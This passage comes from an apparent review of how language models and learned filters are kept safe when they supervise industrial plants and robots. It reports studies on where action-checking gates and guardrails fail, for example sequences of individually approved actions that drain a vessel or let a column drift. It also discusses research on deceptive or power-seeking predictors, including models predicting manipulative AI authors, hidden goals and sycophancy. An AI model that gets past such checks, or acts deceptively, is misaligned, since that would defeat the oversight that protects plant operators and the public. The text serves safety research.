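If a hallucinated setpoint makes the controller request 15 kW, the filter reduces the power to 10 kW when the water is at 40 degrees and to 8.1 kW at 55 degrees. At the temperature limit, it allows 7.5 kW, just enough to hold the temperature. A request for 5 kW passes unchanged.

This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the equation for the plant. If the heater is 20% stronger than the engineer believed, the same filter lets the water settle at about 65 degrees, five above the limit. Engineers can add a margin for such errors if they know roughly how large the errors are. The guarantee also requires the heater to respond to commands, since reducing the requested power has no effect if the heater is stuck on.

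### Supervisors in simulated plants

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested a language model on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant that is unstable without control. Conventional loops adjusted the valves every 36 seconds. The model made a decision when an alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. It could change setpoints, start approved procedures, switch on protective functions that engineers had prepared, shut down the plant or do nothing. It could not move a valve directly, and a program checked every proposal.

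The test covered 13 scenarios, each with three patterns of measurement noise. The plant stayed within its hard limits in 24 of the 39 runs with the conventional loops alone, and in all 39 with Claude Sonnet 5 as supervisor. It also stayed within them in all 39 without a language model when the protective functions were on from the start.

A table of fixed rules, given the same options as the model, kept the plant within limits just as well, but the model was better at diagnosis. In the 15 runs where the conventional loops had failed, the model identified the true cause at some point in every run, while the rule table did so in two. This could help an operator decide what to repair. But engineers had prepared a remedy for every fault in the test, so the result does not show how the model would handle a fault that had no prepared remedy.

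Alhazmi then removed the program's checks and repeated the runs with Sonnet 5, and the plant again stayed within limits in all 39 runs. This is encouraging evidence about the model's decisions in these scenarios, but it shows little about the value of the checks because there was almost nothing for them to stop.

Alhazmi also tested two cheaper models and Sonnet 5 with less reasoning. Three of the 156 runs with a language model ended in an automatic shutdown, and the program that checked the actions had approved every one that led to them. In one run, GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that would have passed by itself, and its changes, each acceptable on its own, together drained a vessel. The program judged one action at a time, using a simulation that did not include the true disturbance.

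The same weakness appears in Rosenthal (2026), *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it, and its controller keeps the products drawn from the top and bottom at their target purity. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash set new purity targets for a simulated column. A conventional model predictive controller, which uses an equation describing the plant to plan its next moves, then adjusted the column to meet those targets.

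In some versions, a gate tested each proposal first. It copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and checked it against nine limits. If the copy broke a limit, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted. No exact copy of a real plant exists, so the gate would probably do worse outside a simulation.

At one operating point, after a 20% rise in the feed, the model stopped following the specification in six of ten runs without the gate. It used whatever purity the column was producing as the new target, and the column drifted. The gate reduced the median accumulated error from 6.40 to 0.49, but it could not stop the drift from starting, because each early step looked safe for the next 30 minutes. When the model eventually proposed returning to the specification, the gate rejected the change as too abrupt. Adding one line to the prompt prevented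 the drift in all ten runs of a follow-up test.

Rosenthal also measured when adding the model helps the column. When the column started away from its targets, the model reduced the 95th-percentile accumulated error from 162 under the conventional controller alone to 59. When the column started on target and the feed changed, the model raised the error from 0.38 to 3.90. In the second case, the supervisor's best choice was to leave the targets alone. Rosenthal therefore recommends using the conventional controller by default and calling on a gated language model only when the plant needs a new plan.

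### Filters that learn what is safe

A control barrier function requires a usable equation for the plant. Pandya, Bland and colleagues wanted a filter for situations that a language model knows only through text. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), they trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, to estimate the safety value

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge0}\,\ell(s_t)$$

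Here $z$ is the model's internal representation of the situation, $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, and $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance to the nearest failure in the true state $s_t$. The value is how close the system will come to failure if it does everything possible to avoid it. A negative value means that failure is already unavoidable. The filter, called ReGuard, allows an action if it predicts that the system could still recover afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes its own action.

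In Pandya and colleagues' driving simulation, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles towards a goal. At each step, the model receives a text description of the car's surroundings and steers left, right or straight ahead. The researchers first let each system's recovery actions steer the car all the time.

| System steering the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the exact position, not text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
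| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The large gap between ReGuard and the model trained on single actions supports training on eventual outcomes, because an action can look harmless and still make a later crash unavoidable. The comparison with the GPT models is weaker evidence, since they had no training for the task and newer ones may do better.

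However, ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It correctly allowed 99% of the actions from which it could recover, but it identified only 56% of those from which it failed to recover, and the second figure matters more for a safety device.

In a further test, other language models drove and ReGuard intervened only when it predicted danger. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a guardrail that could only refuse an action. That guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it intervened. The guardrail didn't help the models reach the goal more often. A real car at speed has to do something after a refusal, so a filter needs a recovery action as well as a way to detect danger.

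Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and do not propose that language models drive cars. Their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to failure. The method extends filtering to situations that are hard to describe with equations, but it replaces the verified part of the system with another neural network. ReGuard's failure rate is near 19%, so it is much further from a functional safety device than its role as a filter might suggest.

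### Filters for robots

Filters can also be added to robot models that choose their own movements. *VLSA* (2025) adds a filter called AEGIS, which changes the robot's movement only as much as needed to stay within safety limits. When π0.5 controlled an arm that moved without rotating, the filter raised the share of trials without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%.

Moving hazards are more difficult. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a new filter reduced collisions from 66% of trials to 27%, compared with 36% for AEGIS. The robot completed its task without a collision in 50% of trials, up from 29%. Its overall success rate hardly changed (61% with the filter, 63% without), although the test could not rule out a loss of three percentage points.

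Even with the better filter, more than a quarter of trials had a collision, which is far too many for work near people. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the filter knows where the obstacles are, which a camera may not show reliably. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters that receive exact positions with filters that use camera images. The filters with exact positions were more reliable, while those with images still had high collision rates in grasping and wiping tasks.

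### Who sets the limits

Someone has to tell the filter what counts as unsafe. For the water tank, an engineer can do this with one number. For a household robot, what counts as unsafe depends on the home and the people in it, and Pandya and colleagues describe how to specify safety for AI systems as an open research problem. ReGuard has to learn each set of limits in advance, so a user cannot simply give it a new one.

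Language models could help by turning instructions into limits. Du and Chan include constraints among the parameters the model may set. This is useful for ordinary operating limits, such as a lower speed when a note mentions ice. But the limits that protect against the model's mistakes have to be outside its control, or one hallucination could change both the command and the limit meant to block it.

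A limit can also be too strict for the plant. Rosenthal specified a purity of 0.99 for the column's top product and also made 0.99 the highest value the gate allowed. Tiny overshoots therefore counted as violations, and 534 of the gate's 590 interventions involved this limit. At one operating point where the column otherwise behaved well, the gate blocked the first proposal in all 50 runs. It had no earlier target to fall back on, so every run ended there.

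Some dangers are hard to express as limits. A barrier function can use only quantities that sensors measure or that the controller estimates from sensor readings. It can keep a robot's arm away from a person, but it would not stop the arm from putting a bottle of bleach among the soft drinks if every position and speed stayed within its limit. A filter could include a rule about bleach if someone had thought of it and a camera could recognise the bottle, but then someone would again have to list every situation in advance.

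Another language model could judge whether an action makes sense, but its judgement would need an error bound too. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents that change cloud computing systems, similarly distinguishes safety shields, which usually enforce formal limits on a system's state, from checks for mistakes of meaning, which remain probabilistic and depend on good calibration. A supervisor that passes both kinds of check has a guarantee only for the formal limits.

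### What the protection costs

Ullrich and colleagues note that replacing an AI system with a conventional one at a safety threshold works for many kinds of AI, but limits what the AI can do. How much it limits the AI depends on where the threshold is. The robot filter for moving hazards prevented many collisions with little or no measured drop in success, while Rosenthal's purity limit made one operating point unusable.

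A plant can run as well or better when a gate intervenes often. At the column's normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the model's 12 proposals in every run of three test conditions and used the original specification instead. The accumulated error stayed the same in one condition. It fell in the other two because the gate had almost completely removed the language model from the loop. When the feed dropped by 20%, for example, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it.

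## The case that a pure predictor is safer than a goal-seeking agent

A fourth position focuses on what developers train a model to do, rather than on safety filters that limit it once it is running. Its proponents argue that a model trained only to predict is safer than one trained to achieve results, because log loss rewards accurate predictions and not effects on the world.

Suppose developers reward an agent for keeping the number of alarms in a plant low. The agent could earn the reward by disconnecting the alarm sensors. A model trained to predict the next token in the plant's records has no such incentive, because the correct token is already in the record and the model's output cannot change it. If someone asks the model how many alarms there would be with the sensors disconnected, the right answer is none, but the model's training loss is the same whether or not anyone then disconnects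 them.

### Conditioning a predictive model

Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this position in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They accept that nobody knows what a language model computes internally, and that it could be a loose collection of heuristics or even a power-seeking agent that only pretends to predict. They think next-token training is relatively unlikely to produce such a deceptive agent, partly because the objective is so simple. They ask what people could safely do with a model that really is a predictor.

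"Conditioning Predictive Models" compares the model's training data to the view from a camera. The camera is the whole process by which people write about events, websites publish the text, and developers collect, filter and tokenise it. To predict what the camera will show, the model has to estimate the state of the world the camera is recording. A prompt works as an observation of that world. Given the first half of a maintenance report, the model infers what kind of plant, fault and engineer probably produced it, and predicts the second half accordingly. Choosing prompts so that the model predicts something useful and safe is called conditioning.

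A user can condition the model only on observations, never directly on facts. A gauge reading of 80°C, for example, could come from a tank at 80°C or from a broken gauge. This makes it dangerous to plan with such a model. If a program used the model to find the action that would lead to the best gauge readings and then carried it out, that action might be tampering with the gauge. Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose instead that the model predict the work competent people would produce without any AI involved, and that users read the result.

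Their main example is research on how to make AI safe. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists, which is what most articles with that title would probably say. When they added that the text was a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a solution. The added detail had changed the kind of author the model was predicting. But a predicted report may claim to solve a problem without solving it, so the user still has to check.

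Hubinger and colleagues suggest attaching the true date and web address to every training text. A prompt could then specify a reliable source, and the model would be less likely to treat the prompt as fiction or a joke.

### When the likely author is a dangerous AI

Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the model will predict text written by other AI systems. In one test, GPT-3.5 wrote a short essay on the future of AI that ended with a statement that an AI had written it. AI-written text was already common enough to be a plausible continuation, and they expect its share of training data to grow.

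Asking for better work makes an AI author more likely. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly the work of two great players, whereas by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. Suppose that AI systems write 10% of the reports on some subject, and that one in 100 of their reports is brilliant, compared with one in 10,000 of those by people. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an AI wrote a brilliant report is

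$$\frac{0.1\times0.01}{0.1\times0.01+0.9\times0.0001}\approx0.92$$

A prompt that calls for brilliance therefore raises the probability of an AI author from 10% to 92%. If the most likely such author is a system whose goal is to manipulate its readers, an accurate predictor will produce manipulative text without having any goal of its own. The training data need not contain an example of such a system, since the model only has to infer that one could exist. The imitation does not have to be perfect either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to taking advice from a person doing their best to act like a malicious superintelligence.

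This makes the argument partly circular. Conditioning works well if dangerous AI systems are unlikely to exist and fails if they are likely, so by itself it does little to reduce the overall risk. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users need prompts that make a human author more probable, but they still regard conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from a language model. The problem is smaller for routine tasks, such as summarising a shift log, because people often do them well.

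### Separating facts from claims

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are less confident in ordinary next-token training. They argue that a model trained to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Staying in operation and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a capable system that acquires goals by accident could become dangerous whatever they are.

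Their alternative, called Scientist AI, is a design rather than a working system. Its predictor $Q$ takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and estimates the probability that $y$ is true. The target is

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

where $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ observations and $P_0$ is a prior, a starting distribution that might favour simple causal explanations. The result of updating the prior on the data is called the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the type of model, and never on what the answers would bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong.

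Contextualisation prepares the data by having a program label each record as either a factual observation, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or a communication act, which records that a particular source made a statement at a particular time. Most text belongs to the second group. For example, "Valve 7 is closed" in an operator's log becomes "The operator wrote at 06:00 that valve 7 was closed", which is true even if the operator was mistaken about the valve.

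Whether the valve was closed is then a separate, unobserved variable. Suppose it is closed half the time. Operators write "closed" in 95% of the cases in which it is closed and in 30% of those in which it is open, because they sometimes copy the previous entry. An ideal next-token predictor gives "closed" a probability of 62.5%, which is how often operators write it. An ideal Scientist AI gives a probability of 50% that the valve is closed before it receives the log entry, and afterwards

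$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.30}=0.76$$

A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record, and the predictor assigns probabilities to them. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include among its proposals the statement that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to rely heavily on such facts because one fact can explain many records. For example, a closed valve can explain a log entry, low flow and a rising level upstream. They treat this expectation as an assumption that needs testing.

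| | Next-token prediction | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text as people wrote it | Statements labelled as observations or claims |
| Output | Probability of the next token | Probability that a statement is true |
| Ideal result | The frequencies in the text | The Bayesian posterior |
| Effect of a false claim | The model learns to reproduce it | The model learns that someone made it |

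Bengio and colleagues would not start from an existing language model, because their argument requires contextualised data. They argue that training on such data would lose nothing in principle, since "the next token is 'open'" is a statement with a probability. But they report no experiments, and they say what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

Using the label "factual observation" in a plant would also require care, because sensors can drift. If a sensor reads 83°C, it is safe to treat that as a fact about what the sensor reported, but not as a fact about the water's temperature.

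### Keeping consequences out of training

Bengio and colleagues also require consequence invariance, which means that training may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects its answers have, or would have, on the world. The rule covers the loss, the parameter updates and the choice of which saved version to release. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers. Developers may also record what happened after a release and use it as data in a later training run, but not to score the current predictor.

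The formal version of the argument uses symmetry. If neither the past nor the prior distinguishes two possible futures, training must treat them alike. In one example, a value $z$ moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer $z$ without making an error. It could bring $z$ to 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever $z$ was below 10 and 1/4 whenever $z$ was above 10.

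Left and right are mirror images here, so a predictor that respects the symmetry and gives 3/4 at −5 must give 1/4 at +5. To steer towards 10, it would have to give 3/4 at both. The symmetry therefore rules out a hidden setpoint of 10, but as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, it still permits one of 0.

### The theorem on coordinated deception

Even without a reward for harmful effects, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The theorem limits the probability of this for a predictor behind a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, compared with giving no answer. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the software withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, despite the guardrail, its answers over a whole deployment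 raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set margin.

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. To get a long harmful plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in ways that fit together. The theorem states that

$$\Pr(\text{training gives a dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, where each band contains randomly initialised predictors with similar loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

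The proof takes a few lines, and the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Nobody can compute either directly in practice. To argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence invariance, since training that receives no signal about harm does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

For $R_{\text{shell}}$, they give the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all of them.

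Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative. Their theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the number is so small because its calculation does. If a single flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate slow harms, caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors had it, 1% would be dangerous. They concede in the appendix that the estimate can fail when harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises. Researchers could refute a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but a failed search would not confirm it.

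A simpler result does not depend on either number. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. This result does not cover a predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only hidden goals that arise within the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, and systems in which several predictors interact. They also leave agents built on top of the predictor to future work. The people who deploy the system have to specify the harm, and the data have to contain enough information to recognise it.

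The argument does not cover ordinary mistakes, and this omission matters most for control systems. A single wrong judgment that a burner is lit could leave its gas valve open, without any deception or coordination between errors. Functional safety is largely about such failures, so even a complete proof that the predictor has no hidden goals would not establish the predictor's dangerous failure rate.

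The guardrail also depends on it being safe to give no answer. This is usually true of a question-answering service, but an unstable plant needs commands continuously. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent would need a conservative default action. In a plant, a conventional controller behind a verified safety filter could supply that action.

### When a prediction becomes a move

A program can turn a predictor into an agent by carrying out its predictions. A model that predicts the next move in recorded chess games plays chess once software makes the predicted moves on the board. RT-2's predictions moved a robot's arm in the same way. The people in the recordings had goals, so carrying out accurate predictions of their actions serves those goals, even though the loss contained no goal.

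Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if its predictor is not. They reply that the goals should be in ordinary code that people can read and audit. The code could query the predictor for the probability that a tank will overflow if the drain stays shut, rather than for an operator's next action, and open the drain if that probability exceeds 1%.

This reply addresses hidden goals better than bad decisions, since a safe predictor does not guarantee a safe system. An auditor can check the 1% rule but not every probability that triggers it. If the code instead searches thousands of possible actions for the best predicted result, it can choose one that scores best only because the predictor is wrong about it, as planners do with a model of the plant.

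### Pressures from reward training

The most widely used language models are not pure predictors, because their developers also train them with rewards. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that reward training can still count as conditioning if a penalty keeps the model close to its original distribution. In this interpretation, the reward is evidence about which author the model should predict, and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ from the formula for reward training weights each response as evidence does in Bayes' rule. They are unsure whether this interpretation fits models trained on human feedback.

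Even if it does, the author who earns the highest ratings may not be the most honest one. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Their argument excludes models trained on signals about consequences, and they count reward for an answer's effect on raters as such a signal. The argument therefore does not cover today's chatbots and agents, or robot models that learn from rewards for completed tasks.

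Proponents of pure predictors respond to the loss of usefulness by pointing out that the surrounding software can search databases, run simulations and call other tools for the predictor. If a learned component chooses the tools, its training should reward only better predictions. Nobody has shown that such a system could compete with agents trained on the results of their actions. Commercial pressure could also reintroduce selection by effects on the world. A company that kept whichever version earned the most money would be selecting this way even if its training code contained no reward.

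### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning of a petrol shortage can make drivers fill their tanks and so help to cause one. Suppose that the chance of a shortage is $0.2+0.6q$, where $q$ is the announced probability. A predictor that ignores its own influence says 0.2, and the true chance becomes 0.32. If it then announces 0.32, the chance rises to 0.392. The only forecast that comes true solves

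$$q=0.2+0.6q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=0.5$$

If the chance of a shortage is 0.2 with no announcement, announcing the accurate forecast raises it to 0.5.

Bengio and colleagues treat an announcement as an action. The software requests the probability of a shortage *if it announces* $q$, and searches for a $q$ equal to that probability. If several values match, it chooses among them by written criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm. Sometimes no value matches. Suppose a town's flood risk is 80%, but a warning above 50% leads the town to reinforce its dam, which cuts the risk to 10%. No announcement can then be correct, so the software releases the closest one.

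The guardrail could also block the petrol forecast. Announcing a 0.5 probability of a shortage raises the log-odds of one from −1.39 to 0, an increase of 1.39, so a threshold of 1 would stop the announcement. This protects the town from the added risk but leaves it without a warning.

The same example shows why consequence invariance has to cover accuracy measured after release. Suppose developers released several versions and kept the one with the lowest log loss on the events that followed.

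| Announced probability | Resulting chance of a shortage | Average log loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.665 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.665 |

The version that forecasts 0.83 scores better than the one whose forecast is accurate, even though it raises the chance of a shortage to 70% and still overstates the risk. It scores better because outcomes are easier to predict when their odds are further from even. A forecast's effects on the world can therefore change its log loss whenever the forecast can influence the outcome used to score it. This cannot happen with recorded text, but it usually can with outcomes collected from a running plant.

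### Predictive guardrails in practice

Scientist AI's predictor could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with ordinary language models. The experiment shows how much current models' predictions help an agent act safely, but it does not test Bengio's theorem.

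The experiment compared three settings. In the first, an agent acted without a separate predictor. In the second, it could query a predictor about the consequences of an action but could ignore the answer. In the third, the predictor checked each eligible action before the agent carried it out, and the agent had to revise any action the check blocked. Four language models served as agents, each with a copy of itself as the predictor. They worked on digital office tasks with rules about access and privacy, and on simulated household tasks.

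Each cell gives the results with no prediction, optional prediction and enforced prediction, in that order. The first two result columns give scores out of 100 for the office tasks. The last column gives the percentage of household runs in which the agent finished the task and passed all the safety checks.

| Agent | Office: following safety rules | Office: task completion | Household: safe success |
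|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

Enforced prediction improved all four agents' compliance with the office rules by 3 to 10 points, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. In the household, it clearly helped only Gemini, and the other three had fewer safe successes than without prediction. Optional prediction had little consistent effect, partly because the agents seldom used it in the household. GPT never used it there, and Gemini, which used it most often, did so in 16% of runs.

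Enforced prediction also used about 6.3 times as many tokens per office task as no prediction, and 3.2 times as many per household task.

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs. Several missed many more of the risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next step. Overall accuracy hid this because most actions were harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that never warns is right 95% of the time.

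To test whether the agents used the content of the predictions, Zhao and colleagues altered them in the office tasks with Qwen. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text, while keeping the allow-or-block decision, raised the safety score by 3.5 points and cut task completion by 10.5. Reversing the predictions, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky, gave a safety score of 90.1 but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a high safety score alone is poor evidence that a guardrail has detected risky actions.

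In a last variation, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and it still broke rules later in its runs. Checking one action at a time had the same weakness in Rosenthal's distillation column, where each early step looked harmless. Bengio and colleagues warn that individually acceptable answers can add up to harm, and they leave each system's designers to set a limit for the whole run.

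## Do small errors grow over a long run?

A model that controls a plant may make thousands of decisions in a row, each in a situation that its earlier decisions helped create. A small error rate may be harmless if the plant recovers by itself or the model corrects its mistakes, but it can ruin a long run if each mistake makes the next one more likely or larger.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known argument that errors accumulate comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In the version that Bachmann and Nagarajan set out, the model chooses a wrong token with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, given that every token so far is right. The probability that a run of $H$ tokens contains no error is then

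$$(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a model completes 37% of 100-token runs correctly and 13% of 200-token runs. To complete 99% of 1,000-token runs correctly, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 tokens.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. Suppose instead that a model gets 10% of the tokens wrong in one text out of ten and none in the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of its 100-token runs are free of errors.

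LeCun's argument also assumes that there is only one right answer and that no error can be repaired. A report that calls a valve "fully open" instead of "open" is still a good report. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if the model makes a real mistake, a program around it could check the work, go back and try something else.

Checking for errors may only delay the decline. If a program catches and corrects nine errors out of ten, the per-token error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the share of correct 100-token runs rises from 37% to 90%. But only 37% of 1,000-token runs would be correct.

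The outcome is different if the system can also recover from errors that it missed at first. Suppose a controller leaves the right course with probability $\varepsilon=0.01$ at each step and, once off course, returns with probability $r=0.1$ at each step. However long it runs, the share of time it spends off course levels off at

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r}=\frac{0.01}{0.11}\approx 9\%$$

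If $r$ is zero, the controller never recovers from a mistake, as in LeCun's formula. The value of $r$ depends on the plant and on what the model does after a mistake, so it cannot be inferred from the error rate $\varepsilon$.

### Learning from an expert's recordings

Next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). The writer of the text is the expert, and each token is an action. Mathematical results about imitation learning can therefore apply to both language models and robots.

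An imitator trains on situations that the expert reached but has to act in situations that its own actions lead to. A self-driving car that drifts slightly towards the kerb gets a camera view that appears in few of its training recordings, because good drivers seldom drift. Its next action is therefore more likely to be wrong. In language modelling, this mismatch is called exposure bias.

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon $H$, the number of steps in the run (recounted in Foster, Block and Misra, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024). In the worst case, the imitator cannot recover from its first error and loses a point at every step from then on. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it loses about 5 points on average in a 100-step run and about 19 in a 200-step run. The loss nearly quadruples because the longer run has twice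 as many chances for an error and leaves about twice as many steps in which to lose points afterward.

One remedy is to keep the expert involved during training. In a method called DAgger, the imitator acts, and the expert supplies the correct actions for the situations the imitator reaches. If the expert could always recover from a single wrong action with little added loss, the imitator's total loss grows only in proportion to $H$. But an expert's time is expensive, and outside a simulator the imitator has to make its mistakes on real equipment.

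Foster and colleagues showed that imitators can often avoid the quadratic growth without this help if they are trained with the log loss. The log loss of a run is the sum of the log losses of its steps, so a model that departs slightly from the expert at every step is penalised each time. Longer recordings therefore contain more evidence against it.

Their result assumes that the expert's behaviour is among the behaviours that the model can represent. As Rohatgi and colleagues restate it, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

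$$D_H^2(\hat P,P^*)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's distribution of complete runs, $\hat P$, and the expert's, $P^*$. (The subscript $H$ does not refer to the horizon.) If each run gets a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's.

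With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and 99% confidence, the model scores at most about 0.06 below the expert, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. Real networks have far more than a million possible settings, but similar bounds exist for infinite families of models.

The bound has no $H$ in it because the score for a whole run cannot exceed 1. If the model can lose a point at every step, the total loss can still grow in proportion to $H$. It can grow with $H^2$ if the expert's choices are partly random, or if designers train a separate model for each step.

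Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they adjusted the scores for the length of the run, the gap between imitator and expert stayed about the same in longer runs for the robot and shrank slightly for the game. In simplified experiments on generating text, length also made little difference, though the results were less clear.

The assumption about the expert is hard to meet in practice. An operator may act on the sound of a pump when the model has no audio input, and no network can represent the distribution of all human text exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied this case, called misspecification, and found that the dependence on $H$ returns. Even if the best available model has a squared distance of only $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, log-loss training can select one with a squared distance of about $\varepsilon^2H$.

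Suppose the best available model has a distance of 0.01, which limits its loss in score to one percentage point. If we ignore constant factors, training could select a model with a distance of 0.1 when runs have 100 steps, and a distance of 1 when they have 10,000. A distance of 1 no longer guarantees anything about the score.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that sums a separate loss for each step, including those in methods like DAgger, can multiply the error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $H$. Ordinary log loss can do even worse, because it rules out an otherwise good model that gives zero probability to even one action the expert took. Smoothing the probabilities and adding a validation step bring the factor back to roughly $H$.

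In principle, the recordings contain enough information to avoid the growth altogether. But the known method has to find the model that does best in its worst comparison with any other model, which is impractical for large networks. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth, even for a simple family of models with fixed internal features.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that errors grow in every misspecified model. The growth is also much slower than LeCun's argument might suggest.

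### When actions are continuous

A language model can choose exactly the same token as the writer, but a robot can't copy a movement exactly. If the expert moves its arm 5 cm, for example, the imitator may move its arm 5.01 cm. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the favourable results for the log loss depend on exact matches, which an imitator of continuous movements almost never achieves. Dividing movements into bins, as RT-2 does, makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can also grow.

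Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even if the plant is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. In their worst case, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error over $H$ steps is its error on the recordings multiplied by a factor that grows like $1.05^H$, up to a ceiling. Before the ceiling applies, this factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

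The core of the proof is a plant with two quantities, $x$ and $y$, which should both be zero. With $u$ and $v$ for the controller's actions and one of the settings that the proof allows, the plant follows

$$x_{t+1}=1.125\,x_t+0.1875\,y_t+u_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=-0.1875\,x_t+0.75\,y_t+v_t$$

Without a controller, both quantities settle to zero. A rise in $x$ lowers $y$, and the lower $y$ then pulls $x$ back down. Where the recordings cover this behaviour, $x$ is always zero and only $y$ varies. The expert sets $u=-0.1875\,y$, which cancels the effect of $y$ and keeps $x$ at zero.

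An imitator that copies this action also cancels the pull that would have corrected an error in $x$, so it has to correct $x$ directly. It cannot learn how from the recordings, because they fit a second plant equally well, in which $x$ changes sign at every step and needs the opposite correction.

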